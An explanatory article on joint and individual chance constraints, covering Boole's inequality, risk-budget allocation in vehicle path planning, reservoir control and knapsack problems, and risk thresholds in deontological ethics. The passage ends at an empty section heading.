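# Joint and individual chance constraints: sharing a risk budget across many decisions

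## Limits on each act and limits on a whole plan

A chance constraint requires the probability of violating some condition to stay at or below a stated level. Engineers use chance constraints to plan the flight of an aircraft or the output of a power grid when weather and demand are uncertain. Some moral philosophers use a rule of the same form to decide when a risk of doing wrong is small enough to accept. In both fields, the limit can apply to each act alone or to a whole series of acts, and the two can give very different results. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, each with a 0.1% chance of violating its condition. Every step meets a limit of 0.1%, but if the steps are independent, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%.

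The probability of at least one violation grows with the length of the plan. It passes 50% at 693 steps and reaches about 63% at 1,000, even though the risk at each step stays the same.

### Individual and joint chance constraints

Write Aᵢ for the event that step i violates its condition. An individual chance constraint limits the probability of one such event:

P(Aᵢ) ≤ εᵢ

A joint chance constraint limits the probability that at least one violation occurs anywhere in the plan:

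P(A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ) ≤ Δ

The number Δ is the plan's risk budget, the total probability of violation that the planner will accept. Work on optimisation usually states the same requirement as a minimum probability, 1 − Δ, that all the conditions hold. In *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information*, Küçükyavuz and Jiang (2021) call a constraint individual if the number m of conditions inside the probability is 1, and joint if m is larger. They give 0.05 or less as a typical choice for the permitted risk.

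Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, describe a passenger who wants a small automated aircraft to fly from Provincetown to Bedford by way of a scenic region. The passenger accepts less than a 1% chance of failing to meet these goals, but only a 0.0001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone at any point on the way. Both limits are joint. The passenger has no reason to care when the aircraft might enter a storm, and a separate limit for each minute would not specify the risk of the whole flight.

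A limit on the joint risk also applies to each step. If step i has a violation, so does the plan, so P(Aᵢ) cannot exceed the joint probability. In a plan with a joint risk of 0.1%, no step has a risk above 0.1%. But as the 100 steps above show, a limit on each step does not guarantee the same limit on the whole plan.

What counts as one condition depends partly on how it is described. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, point out that any joint constraint is equivalent to an individual constraint on the worst case. If step i is safe whenever some quantity fᵢ is at most zero, then all the steps are safe exactly when the largest fᵢ is at most zero, so a single constraint on that maximum can replace the joint constraint. This rewriting does not change the risk, though they warn that it can make the problem harder to solve. Someone therefore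 still has to decide which event to limit, because the mathematics does not settle it.

An example from Küçükyavuz and Jiang shows why joint constraints are also harder to satisfy well. A planner sets two quantities, each of which has to cover a random requirement, and wants both requirements covered with probability at least 60%. Taken separately, the lowest levels that reach 60% are 0.25 for the first quantity, which covers its requirement in 60% of cases, and 1.25 for the second, which covers its requirement in 66%. But their table of scenarios implies that these two levels cover both requirements together in only 40% of cases. There are three minimal ways to reach 60% jointly: 0.75 and 1.25, 0.5 and 1.5, or 0.25 and 2. None of these is lower than another in both quantities, so the planner has to compare their costs. That is easy with two conditions and nine scenarios. In general, though,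 Küçükyavuz and Jiang report that the joint version is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly, whereas a single condition of the same type reduces to one fixed safety margin.

The distinction comes from stochastic programming, the branch of optimisation that deals with uncertain data. Geng and Xie trace the first chance-constrained program to a 1958 paper by Charnes and colleagues, and cite Miller and Wagner's 1965 work for the joint form. Prékopa then proposed a general form of the constraint, according to *Convexity of chance constraints for elliptical and skewed distributions with copula structures* (2025). In their survey, Küçükyavuz and Jiang name the same people as the first to study individual or joint constraints.

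### Boole's inequality and the expected number of violations

The step risks do not determine the joint risk, but they do put a ceiling on it. By Boole's inequality, also known as the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities:

P(A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₙ)

To prove the inequality, we can sort the runs that contain a violation by the step where the first one happens. Let Bᵢ be the event that step i violates its condition and no earlier step does. Every run with a violation has exactly one first violation, so exactly one of the events B₁, …, Bₙ happens in it. The probability of at least one violation is therefore P(B₁) + … + P(Bₙ). Bᵢ can happen only if Aᵢ does, so P(Bᵢ) ≤ P(Aᵢ), and adding up over the steps gives the inequality. The proof does not assume independence, which is why engineers can rely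 on the inequality when they know little about how failures are related.

The sum on the right is the expected number of violations in one run of the plan. To see this, let N be the number of violations, and let Iᵢ equal 1 if step i violates its condition and 0 otherwise, so that N = I₁ + … + Iₙ. The expected value of Iᵢ is 1 × P(Aᵢ) + 0 × (1 − P(Aᵢ)) = P(Aᵢ). Expected values add up whether or not the quantities are independent, so the expected value of N is P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ). For the 100 steps it is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, or an average of one violation per ten runs. Boole's inequality therefore means that the chance of at least one violation cannot exceed the expected number of violations. The two can differ because a run with three violations adds three to the count but is only one bad run. The difference is exactly the expected number of violations after the first in a run.

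Capping a plan's expected cost does not, in general, guarantee a strict bound on the probability of violation, which is why Ono and colleagues object to planning methods that use only such a cap. But if the cost is the number of violations, capping its expected value at Δ does keep the joint risk at or below Δ. This cap may be much stricter than the planner needs.

Engineers can also use Boole's inequality to enforce a joint limit through individual ones, by dividing the risk budget among the steps. If the individual limits sum to no more than Δ, any plan that meets all of them also meets the joint limit. With equal limits, keeping the 100-step plan within a joint risk of 0.1% would mean limiting each step to 0.001%.

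### What dependence does to the 100 steps

How close the joint risk comes to the ceiling depends on whether violations tend to occur together. With the same 100 steps at 0.1% each, all of the following are possible.

| How the violations are related | Chance of at least one violation | Expected number of violations |
|---|---|---|
| They exclude one another | 10% | 0.1 |
| They are independent | about 9.5% | 0.1 |
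| They always occur together | 0.1% | 0.1 |

If violations exclude one another, for instance because the first one destroys the vehicle, no run has more than one, and the joint risk equals the sum of the individual risks. At the opposite extreme, a single hidden fault, such as a badly calibrated altimeter, might cause a violation at every step or at none. Then 999 plans in 1,000 have no violations and the remaining one has 100. The average is still 0.1 violations per plan, but the whole plan has the same 0.1% risk as each step, so in this case the limit on each step also holds for the whole plan.

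When the steps are independent, the joint risk is close to the ceiling because only about 0.46% of runs have more than one violation. The two are close only when the sum of the individual risks is small. With 1,000 independent steps, the sum reaches 100%, so the ceiling rules nothing out, while the true joint risk is about 63%.

In general, the joint risk lies between the largest single-step risk and the sum of all the step risks. For the 100 steps, that range is 0.1% to 10%. Narrowing it requires a model of how the failures depend on each other, because measuring the steps separately, however carefully, won't narrow it. A common tool is the copula, a function that joins the probability distributions of separate quantities into a single joint distribution. *Convexity of chance constraints for elliptical and skewed distributions with copula structures* treats the difficult case in which the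 copula itself depends on the decision, so changing the plan also changes how strongly the failures depend on each other.

### Moral constraints under uncertainty

Moral philosophers use the word "constraint" for a rule against a kind of act. *Deontological ethics* (McNaughton and Rawling, 2011) defines constraints as moral restrictions that may require a person not to maximise the good, and that do not stem from special relationships to others. A constraint against killing the innocent, for example, forbids killing one innocent person even when doing so would prevent several other killings. Some deontologists, including Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe, have held that certain constraints are absolute, meaning that no consequences could justify breaking them.

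Such a rule includes no probability, and people often have to act without knowing whether they will break it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* lists several ways this happens. I may not know whether my act will cause a death. I may know that it will kill the person who endangers me, but not whether that person is a wrongful aggressor, whom I am permitted to kill in self-defence, or an innocent threat, whom I am not. I may have forgotten the details of a promise, or be unsure of my own motives.

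*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) gives three answers for someone who thinks an act has probability p of violating an absolute constraint.

The first, which he calls Zero Risk Tolerance, rules out any act with p above zero, however much good it would do. He objects that almost every act has some tiny chance of being almost any kind of act. Whatever I do today might break a promise I made and no longer remember, so an absolute duty to keep promises would make every act wrong. The encyclopedia's plainer example is driving a friend to the airport, which is permissible although it carries some risk of killing a pedestrian.

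Zero tolerance looks more workable if the constraint covers only harm that the agent intends, as in absolutist versions of the doctrine of double effect. A pilot who attacks a military target cannot know whether he will kill civilians, but perhaps he can know for certain that he does not intend to. Huemer considers two replies. The first is that unconscious intentions might exist, so perhaps nobody can be quite certain of their own intentions. An absolutist could answer this by restricting the rule to conscious intentions. Huemer considers the second reply more serious, and I think it is harder to answer. The rule protects the innocent, and a person can fully intend to harm somebody without knowing whether that person is innocent, so there is as much uncertainty as before, but now about the victim's status rather than the agent's intention.

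Huemer's second answer, Maximal Risk Tolerance, applies the absolute ban only when p = 1. At any lower probability, good enough consequences can justify the act. Since hardly anything is certain, the ban would almost never apply, so there would be little point in having it.

The third answer, the risk-threshold view, sets a threshold t between 0 and 1. An act whose risk exceeds t is forbidden whatever its consequences, while an act whose risk is below t may be permissible if it does enough good. In engineers' terms, this is an individual chance constraint on each act, at level t. The encyclopedia gives the example of a 0.1% limit on the risk of killing an innocent person. It also raises the worry that any such number is arbitrary, since it is unclear why the limit should be 0.1% rather than 0.2% or 0.01%. An engineer can answer that the customer chose the figure, but a moralist who claims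 that it marks the limit of the permissible needs to give some further reason.

The three answers have different consequences for a series of acts. If every act has zero risk, Boole's inequality guarantees that the whole series has zero risk, so under Zero Risk Tolerance a limit on acts and a limit on plans are equivalent. With any positive threshold, each act can meet the limit while the series exceeds it. A hundred independent acts, each just under the encyclopedia's 0.1%, carry a joint risk of about 9.5%. The same can happen under Maximal Risk Tolerance, but only if the acts are related in particular ways. Suppose that a nurse has two vials, knows that exactly one is lethal, and could give one to each of two patients. Each injection has only a 50% chance of killing, but giving both is certain to kill one patient.

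### Two meanings of "threshold"

The word "threshold" already had another use in this part of ethics. *Deontological Ethics*, Alexander and Moore's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes threshold deontology as the view that a constraint holds until the consequences of obeying it become dire enough. For example, a person may not torture one innocent to save two lives but may do so to save a thousand, if the threshold lies somewhere between. The threshold is the same for every constraint in a simple version of the view, and rises with the gravity of the wrong in a sliding-scale version. In both, the threshold is a level of how much is at stake, and the agent may know for certain that the act violates the constraint.

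The risk-threshold view is about how probable the violation is. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, call it the "threshold view", a name they take from Frank Jackson and Michael Smith. Readers who come to the paper from the literature on torture and catastrophe can easily confuse this view with the threshold view discussed there. A philosopher can hold either view without the other, or both.

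Threshold deontology and risk thresholds both raise the question of why the line should fall where it does, and threshold deontology has puzzles of its own. For instance, if the threatened deaths are one short of the number that would justify killing an innocent person, it may seem permissible to pull one more person into danger so that the killing can go ahead and save them all. But the aggregation problem here, in which acts that each pass the test add up to a plan that fails it, comes from a threshold on probability. An absolutist who would let a million people die before he killed one innocent person has no threshold of stakes, yet he faces this problem as soon as he accepts a 0.1% risk of killing on each of many occasions. Jackson and Smith turned the problem into an argument against risk thresholds as such.

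## Steering a vehicle past an obstacle under a 1% failure limit

Engineers who limit the risk of a whole plan still have to decide how much of that risk each step may take. Splitting it equally is simplest but can waste most of the budget. Ono and colleagues illustrate this with a racing driver who wants to reach the goal as quickly as possible while keeping the chance of hitting a wall during the race below 0.1%. The car never follows its planned path exactly, so the driver leaves a safety margin between the path and the walls. With the same margin everywhere, the car has to take the corner wide. The driver can finish sooner at the same total risk by keeping a narrow margin at the corner, where it shortens the path, and a wide margin along the straight, where driving close to the wall saves no time.

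Ono and colleagues' program, the p-Sulu Planner, makes this choice by calculation. It must first divide a joint limit into shares and then turn each share into a margin.

### Dividing the limit into shares

As before, Aᵢ is the event that step i violates its condition, and Δ is the risk budget. Lemma 1 in Ono and colleagues' paper concerns a list of shares δ₁, …, δₙ, none of them negative. Suppose that

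P(Aᵢ) ≤ δᵢ for every step i, and δ₁ + … + δₙ ≤ Δ.

Then the plan meets the joint limit:

P(A₁ or … or Aₙ) ≤ P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ) ≤ δ₁ + … + δₙ ≤ Δ.

The first inequality is Boole's, and the other two restate the conditions on the shares.

Splitting the joint constraint into individual constraints replaces one hard calculation with several easy ones. To find the joint probability directly, the planner would have to integrate a distribution over many dimensions, and that integral has no general formula. Each individual constraint involves the distribution of only one quantity.

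The converse of the lemma is false, because a plan can meet the joint limit even when no division of the budget covers its step risks. For example, the 100 steps with a single hidden fault meet a joint limit of 0.1%, but no shares totalling 0.1% would cover their individual risks.

Earlier planners that used Boole's inequality gave every step the same fixed share. Ono and colleagues choose the shares together with the path. The planner can then set each share equal to the risk that the step actually takes, so the step risks only have to sum to no more than Δ. This is the same as capping the expected number of violations at Δ. Fixed shares are stricter because they rule out a plan in which one step exceeds its share, even if all the other steps use almost none of theirs.

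A plan can therefore waste its budget in two ways. The conservatism, meaning the gap between Δ and the true probability of failure, splits exactly into two parts:

Δ − P(A₁ or … or Aₙ) = [Δ − ΣP(Aᵢ)] + [ΣP(Aᵢ) − P(A₁ or … or Aₙ)].

The first bracket is the part of the risk budget that no step uses. The second is the loss from Boole's inequality, which counts a run twice if it has two violations. Dividing the budget better among the steps can reduce the first bracket to zero, but it does not stop the double counting in the second.

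### Turning a share into a safety margin

Suppose that a wall stands at position g and the plan puts the vehicle at position ȳ, on the safe side of it. Random disturbances move the vehicle, so that its actual position y has a Gaussian distribution with mean ȳ and standard deviation σ. The chance that it ends up beyond the wall is

P(y > g) = 1 − Φ((g − ȳ)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is at most z. This chance is at most δ exactly when

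g − ȳ ≥ σ Φ⁻¹(1 − δ).

The right-hand side is the safety margin. The condition on the random position is now a condition on the planned position, which a computer can check immediately. The two conditions are equivalent, so the conversion adds no conservatism, unlike Lemma 1. Ono and colleagues prove this equivalence for a wall at any angle, with σ measured perpendicular to the wall.

| Share of risk δ | Margin, in standard deviations |
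|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 |
| 0.01% | 3.72 |
| 0.001% | 4.26 |

Cutting the risk of a step to a tenth widens its margin by less than one standard deviation. A planner can therefore take risk away from steps that don't need it without widening their margins much. Suppose the race has one step at the corner and nine on the straight, with a total budget of 0.1%. Equal shares of 0.01% require a margin of 3.72 standard deviations at every step. If each step on the straight gets only 0.001%, the corner can have the remaining 0.091%. Its margin falls to about 3.12 standard deviations, a reduction of 16%, while the margins on the straight rise to 4.26. If the track is wide enough, the wider margins on the straight don't slow the vehicle.

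If several steps are close to a wall, it is usually better to spread the risk among them than to give it all to the corner, because each increase in a step's share narrows its margin by less than the one before. Raising a share from 0.1% to 0.2% narrows the margin by 0.21 standard deviations, but raising it from 1.0% to 1.1% narrows it by only 0.04. This diminishing return also makes the problem tractable, because the margin is a convex function of the share as long as no share exceeds 50%. If there are no obstacles, standard methods of convex optimisation can then find the best path and the best shares together. Ono and colleagues therefore assume that the overall failure limit, Δ, is at most 50%, and remark that hardly any user would accept more.

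The margin also depends on σ, which usually grows over the plan. In the experiment described below, a random disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.01 shifts the vehicle in each direction at every step. If the starting position is certain and nothing corrects the errors, the standard deviation after k steps is 0.01 × √k. After nine steps it is 0.03, so a 0.1% share requires a margin of about 0.093 and a 1% share requires about 0.070. A vehicle that measures its position and steers back towards the planned path keeps σ smaller, so it can pass closer to a wall at the same risk. But correcting a large error might require more acceleration than the engine can deliver, which would make the Gaussian calculation invalid. Ono and colleagues therefore treat engine saturation as another kind of violation, with its own share of the risk budget.

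### A hundred randomly placed obstacles

An obstacle is harder to plan around than a wall, because the vehicle can pass it on either side. The vehicle is outside a rectangle exactly when it is beyond at least one of the four edges, so the planner picks one edge for each time step and keeps the vehicle beyond it by the required margin. Different choices of edges lead to different routes. The planner searches through them with branch and bound, a method that discards whole groups of choices that provably cannot beat the best plan found so far.

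Ono and colleagues tested this part of the planner on a square with sides of length 1. The vehicle started in one corner and had ten time steps to reach the opposite corner. In each of 100 runs, they placed an obstacle with sides of 0.6 at random inside the square. The limit on the probability of failure over the whole trip was 1%. After each run, they estimated the plan's true failure rate from a million simulated trips. The cost in the table below measures how much the vehicle has to accelerate.

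| Method | Average failure rate | Average cost | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fixed shares | 0.0002 | 0.726 | 0.42 s |
| Optimised shares, no feedback | 0.0095 | 0.672 | 25.0 s |
| Optimised shares, with feedback | 0.0096 | 0.666 | 54.8 s |
| 100 random samples | 0.124 | 0.635 | 41.7 s |

The paper gives the failure limit as 0.001 in one sentence, but as 0.01 in the problem description and the results caption. Only 0.01 fits the results, since the optimised plans would have exceeded a limit of 0.001 by a factor of almost ten.

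With equal shares, the vehicle used about a fiftieth of the 1% risk that the user had allowed, leaving 0.98 percentage points unused. The optimised plans reached 0.96%, so their two kinds of waste together came to 0.04 percentage points. Since both planners relied on Boole's inequality, most of the waste in this problem came from the equal shares rather than the inequality. This is probably because the vehicle is near the obstacle for only a few of the ten steps, and the other steps could not use their shares.

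Optimising the shares reduced the average cost by about 8%, and the optimised plan had the lower cost in all 100 runs. The saving is modest for a failure rate more than 40 times as high because margins change slowly with risk. If all the risk fell on a single step, a 0.02% risk would require a margin of about 3.5 standard deviations, and a 1% risk about 2.3. Whether the saving is worth the extra risk depends on how bad a failure would be. The user in this experiment accepted a 1% risk, so the planner does not penalise any risk below that. A user who would accept the higher cost to keep the risk at 0.02% would need to set a lower limit.

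Feedback accounts for little of the improvement. Without it, the planner still reached a failure rate of 0.0095 at a cost of 0.672. The main drawback is computing time. The optimised planner with feedback took about 130 times as long as the planner with equal shares, although the paper's text gives a factor of two.

Particle Control, the last method in the table, uses random samples of the disturbances instead of Boole's inequality. It looks for the lowest-cost path on which fewer than a fraction Δ of the samples end in failure. With 100 samples and a 1% limit, none of them may fail. In principle this measures the joint risk directly, and with an unlimited number of samples it would find the best plan. But with 100 samples the true failure rate was 12.4%, because the optimiser can find a path that only just avoids failure in those 100 cases, and new disturbances then push the vehicle into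 the obstacle. The plans had a low cost of 0.635, but they broke the 1% limit. More samples would help, but a single run with 300 took 4,596 seconds, and with 1,000 the computer ran out of memory.

Ono and colleagues also tested a planner that replaces the limit on risk with a penalty for each step spent inside the obstacle. They used a simpler vehicle model on a grid of 100 by 100 cells. With a penalty of 1, the planner chose a path straight through the obstacle, with a 100% risk of failure, because the penalty was too small to justify a detour. Larger penalties produced longer and safer paths, but the same penalty led to very different failure rates depending on where the obstacle was. This may be acceptable to a user who knows how large the penalty for failure should be, but a user who wants to guarantee a maximum probability of failure would have to find a new penalty for every map.

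The guarantee from Lemma 1 covers only the vehicle's positions at the ten time steps. A vehicle that is outside the obstacle at steps 4 and 5 might still cut across a corner in between. Shorter steps would reduce this problem, but the risk budget would then have to be split among more conditions.

### When violations occur together

The experiment was a favourable case for Boole's inequality. Ono and colleagues calculate how much the inequality overestimates the probability of failure under three kinds of dependence, assuming each of N conditions uses its full share of the risk budget.

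If violations exclude one another, the plan fails with probability exactly Δ, so there is no conservatism.

If the violations are independent, the probability of failure is 1 − (1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂)…(1 − δₙ). Multiplying this out gives the sum of the shares, minus the products of all pairs of shares, plus smaller terms. The gap between the sum of the shares and the true probability is therefore at most the sum of the products of pairs. That sum cannot exceed Δ²/2, which is why the gap is called second order in Δ. The gap is at most 0.005 percentage points for a budget of 1%, and at most a hundredth of that for a budget of 0.1%. In the obstacle problem, too, the optimised planner came proportionally closer to its limit as the limit became smaller, while the planner with equal shares left about the same proportion unused whatever the limit.

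If all N conditions coincide, so that a violation of one is a violation of all, the loss is (N − 1)Δ/N. With ten conditions and a budget of 1%, each gets 0.1%. Since they all fail together, the plan also fails with probability 0.1%, which leaves nine tenths of the budget unused. Equal shares are the best that Lemma 1 allows, because the condition with the smallest share determines the risk of the whole plan, and the smallest of N shares can never be more than Δ/N.

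Ono and colleagues argue that most practical problems are nearer to the first case than the last. A vehicle cannot hit two separate obstacles at once, and a collision at one time step does not usually imply collisions at others. Their results suggest some overlap, though. Independent violations would have given a failure rate of at least 0.995%, and the measured average was 0.96%. Position errors persist from one step to the next, so a vehicle that has drifted too close at step 5 is more likely to be too close at step 6. The difference is small enough to ignore in this problem, but the argument about vehicles and obstacles does not apply to systems in which one disturbance affects many conditions at once.

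### Four dams on one river

Cohn, Qi and colleagues simulate the control of four dams on the lower Columbia River in *Real-time Coordination of Cascaded Hydropower under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2026): McNary, John Day, The Dalles and Bonneville. Water from one dam takes three to ten hours to reach the next. The forecast errors at the dams are correlated, and a large release upstream makes the inflow downstream harder to predict. Every hour, the controller must choose releases that keep all four reservoirs between their lower and upper limits with a set probability, such as 95%.

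The simple method divides the permitted 5% equally among eight conditions, a lower and an upper limit for each reservoir, and uses the Gaussian formula to turn each 0.625% share into a margin. Cohn and colleagues compare it with a method that calculates the joint probability of meeting all eight conditions directly, which is feasible because a computer can evaluate a four-dimensional Gaussian distribution numerically. This second method first finds the releases that would produce the most power with no limit on risk. These are usually too risky, so it moves from them towards a release plan known to be safe until the joint probability is exactly 95%. It then adds a linear constraint there that rules out the risky side, optimises again, and repeats the process until the answer stops changing. This works because the set of safe release plans is convex, so a linear constraint at its boundary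 never removes a safe plan.

In a simulated year, this method met the joint target in more hours than the equal split did, at every risk level tested. The equal split is the more cautious of the two, and it probably did worse because in difficult hours no release plan could satisfy all eight margins at once, even though some plan would have met the joint limit.

The new method changes the risk shares and also avoids Boole's inequality, so the comparison does not show how much each change contributes to the improvement. The method shifts risk towards the reservoir under most strain, and Cohn and colleagues prove that it returns to equal shares under steady and symmetric conditions. The paper's headline gains, up to 34.2% less violation of the reservoir limits and up to 12.8 GWh more electricity in a year, come instead from modelling how releases affect the uncertainty downstream.

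Calculating the joint probability takes longer than using the equal split. For four dams, the average time per decision was 121 milliseconds, compared with 24. For an artificial system of twelve dams, it was 1,889 milliseconds, compared with 89. The controller makes one decision an hour, so either method is fast enough.

The limit in this study applies jointly across the reservoirs but separately to each hour. With a limit of 5% an hour, the expected number of hours with a violation could reach 438 in a year of 8,760 hours. The operator may accept that, because a brief drop below a reservoir's usual level is not a disaster. If a single violation were disastrous, the operator would need a joint limit over the hours too.

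### Testing finished plans instead of bounding them

Calculating the joint probability numerically is practical for a few Gaussian quantities, but many problems are larger or have awkward distributions. Dumouchelle, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most*, propose generating many candidate plans and measuring the joint risk of each by simulation. One of their test problems is a knapsack with several capacities, such as weight and volume. The task is to pick the most valuable set of items that stays within all the capacities with a probability of at least 90%, 95% or 99%. One random number per item scales its size in every dimension, so an item that turns out heavier than expected is also bulkier, and violations of the different capacities tend to occur together.

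They compare several methods on 540 such problems with Gaussian uncertainty, including matching and route-planning problems with the same kind of shared uncertainty. The method closest to the obstacle planner with equal shares combines Boole's inequality, an equal split of the risk and Gaussian margins. It met the limit in every problem, but its results were 1.6% to 7.5% worse than the best that any method achieved within the limit. Another cautious method also splits the risk equally, but limits the average of the worst outcomes for each capacity, which is stricter than limiting how often they occur. Its results were 0.9% to 10.4% worse than the best.

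The table of margins helps explain the loss. The largest knapsack problems have ten capacities. At a joint limit of 1%, each gets a share of 0.1%, which requires a margin of 3.09 standard deviations. If the ten violations always occurred together, a margin of 2.33 would be enough. The margin actually needed is between these two. As in the study of the dams, the equal split and the overlap both contribute to the loss, and Dumouchelle and colleagues did not test a method that optimises the shares while keeping Boole's inequality. But all the capacities in these problems have the same level of uncertainty, so unequal shares would help less than they did at the obstacle, and overlap is probably a larger part of the loss.

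The new method, ACCESS, draws a random scenario, which is one possible set of item sizes. It blends this scenario with the average sizes, reduces the capacities by an adjustable amount, and solves the problem as if nothing were uncertain. It then adjusts the blend and the reduction over 15 attempts, checking each solution against 10,000 simulated scenarios. Repeating this for 1,000 starting scenarios gives up to 1,000 candidate plans. The method tests every candidate on a million new scenarios and keeps the most valuable one that meets the limit. The simulation counts a scenario with five violations as one failure, so overlapping violations don't inflate the failure count.

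The average value was within 0.04% of the best known in every group of problems, but in a small minority of problems the chosen plan broke the limit slightly. Picking the best of 1,000 candidates by their test results tends to favor one whose results make it look safer than it is. Dumouchelle and colleagues correct for this with Boole's inequality, this time applied to the candidates instead of the steps. They want at most a 5% chance that the tests overstate any candidate's success rate by more than a certain margin, so they allow each of the 1,000 candidates a 0.005% chance. With a million test scenarios, that margin is only 0.22 percentage points, so a candidate must succeed in 99.22% of the tests to meet a required success rate of 99%. With this correction, every chosen plan met the limit, and the average loss was never more than 0.64%.

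Boole's inequality raises the allowance only slightly here because the chance that the test is wrong about a candidate falls very quickly as the allowance increases. A thousand times more candidates would raise the allowance only from 0.22 to about 0.29 percentage points. By contrast, when the inequality is used to divide the plan's risk among its conditions, each condition's share is inversely proportional to the number of conditions. If the conditions all fail together, the plan's true risk shrinks by the same factor.

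The result also helps explain what went wrong with the 100 samples in the obstacle experiment. Dumouchelle and colleagues tested a method of that type that optimises directly against 1,000 scenarios. At a required success rate of 99%, none of its solutions to the medium and large knapsack problems met the limit on fresh scenarios. ACCESS also relies on samples, but its final test uses a million scenarios that were not used to produce the candidates. ACCESS was much slower on the smallest knapsack problems, averaging 88 seconds compared with 0.1 seconds for the equal split with Gaussian margins. On the largest, the two took about the same time, 129 and 111 seconds.

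All these methods assume that someone can simulate the uncertainty or knows its distribution. Sometimes there are only past observations, and then the individual risks are themselves uncertain. *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (Garatti, Manieri and colleagues, 2026) studies decisions that have to satisfy several criteria, each with its own set of data. It analyses the criteria together, which gives a tighter bound on the joint risk than calculating a cautious upper bound for each criterion from the same data and adding up the bounds. The sum allows for every criterion being as risky as its data could plausibly permit at once, while the joint analysis can exclude some of these combinations. This improvement is separate from the ones above because it comes from knowing the individual risks more precisely as a group. It would be available even if the violations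 were mutually exclusive and Boole's inequality were therefore exact.

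## Iterative risk allocation: moving unused risk to the steps that need it

Most of the obstacle planner's improvement came from choosing unequal shares of the risk budget. *Iterative Risk Allocation* (Ono and Williams, 2008) describes an earlier, simpler way to find such shares. The algorithm starts with equal shares and finds the best plan that fits them. It then moves unused risk to the steps whose limits constrain the plan, and repeats the process.

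This splits the problem into two parts. In the inner problem, the shares are fixed, so every safety margin is a known number, and the computer only has to find the plan that minimizes the objective while keeping those margins. Standard software can do this quickly if the objective is linear or quadratic. The outer problem is to find the shares that make this minimum as low as possible.

### One round by hand

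The algorithm below uses δᵢ for step i's share of the risk budget and rᵢ for the risk that the step actually takes in the current plan.

1. Give each of the n steps an equal share, Δ/n.
2. Find the lowest-cost plan in which no step's risk exceeds its share.
3. Sort the steps. A step's limit binds if rᵢ equals δᵢ, and is slack if rᵢ is lower.
4. Reduce the share of every slack step to αδᵢ + (1 − α)rᵢ, where α is a number between 0 and 1.
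5. Divide the freed risk equally among the steps whose limits bind, and go back to item 2.

The algorithm stops when the cost has almost stopped changing, or when all or none of the limits bind. In the original paper, the inequality in the cost test is reversed. Ayton and Levine (2016) print it correctly in an MIT course handout, also titled *Iterative Risk Allocation*. They also add a small tolerance to the test in item 3, so a limit counts as binding if its share and the actual risk are nearly equal.

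Suppose that a plan has three steps and a budget of 3%, so that each step starts with 1%. The best plan for these shares takes a risk of 0.1% at step 1, 0.2% at step 2 and the full 1% at step 3. With α = 0.7, one round changes the shares like this:

| | Share before | Actual risk | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.73% |
| Step 2 | 1% | 0.2% | 0.76% |
| Step 3 | 1% | 1% | 1.51% |
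| Total | 3% | 1.3% | 3% |

Step 1's new share is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 0.1% = 0.73%, and step 2's is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 0.2% = 0.76%. This frees 0.27% and 0.24%, and the total of 0.51% goes to step 3 because it is the only step with a binding limit. Step 3's safety margin falls from 2.33 to 2.17 standard deviations, so the planner can look for a better plan that passes closer to the wall there.

Setting α to zero would take all the unused risk at once, but it would leave steps 1 and 2 no room to take more risk. A better plan might need to pass slightly closer to the wall at step 1 too, which a share of exactly 0.1% would prevent. With α = 0.7, each slack step keeps 70% of its unused share. If the risks at steps 1 and 2 stayed the same in later rounds, the share of step 3 would rise to 1.87%, then 2.12%, and approach 2.7%. A step that has lost risk can get some back once its own limit binds. In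 their tests, Ono and Williams started α at 0.7 and lowered it by 2% each round, so that later rounds took a larger fraction of the unused risk.

### Why the cost cannot rise

After each round, the old plan satisfies every new limit. A slack step's share falls but stays above the risk the old plan takes there, while a step with a binding limit gets a larger share. The old plan is therefore a candidate when the computer minimizes the objective under the new shares, so the new plan's objective value cannot be higher.

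The shares also sum to Δ after every round, so by the decomposition lemma each round's plan meets the joint limit. A user who runs out of time can stop after any round and use the latest plan.

The argument assumes a plan to start from, but equal shares may be so strict that no plan satisfies them, as probably happened in the difficult hours at the four dams. The algorithm as printed then has no plan to improve, even if an unequal allocation would have allowed one.

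### Where the algorithm can stop too early

If costs never rise and cannot fall below some minimum, they must settle at some level. Ono and Williams acknowledge they have not proved that this level is the lowest possible.

If the algorithm stops because no limit binds, the plan is optimal, since allowing more risk would not improve it. If it stops because every limit binds, there may still be a better allocation. The algorithm only moves risk from slack steps to binding ones, and it doesn't compare binding steps to find which would benefit more from extra risk.

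In a race with two risky places, a hairpin and a gentle bend, the driver has a total risk budget of 2%. Each standard deviation of safety margin adds 10 seconds at the hairpin and 1 second at the bend. With equal shares of 1%, both margins are 2.33 standard deviations and together add about 25.6 seconds. Both limits bind, because a narrower margin would save time at either place, so the algorithm stops after one round. But moving 0.1 percentage points of risk from the bend to the hairpin would save 0.36 seconds at the hairpin and add only 0.04 at the bend. The best allocation gives the hairpin about 1.86% and the bend 0.14%, which reduces the total to about 23.8 seconds.

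Adding a long straight with unused risk would not fix this. The algorithm would take risk from the straight and divide it equally between the hairpin and the bend, although the hairpin gains ten times as much from a narrower margin.

At the best allocation, a small amount of extra risk saves the same amount of time at either place, since otherwise moving risk from one to the other would save time. Testing for this requires knowing how the cost changes with each share. Ono and Williams derive a formula for that rate of change, but even in the simplest case it requires inverting a matrix, and at some allocations the rate has no single value. Their algorithm avoids the calculation by using only the fact that a larger share can never raise the cost of the best plan.

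### Solving for the plan and the shares together

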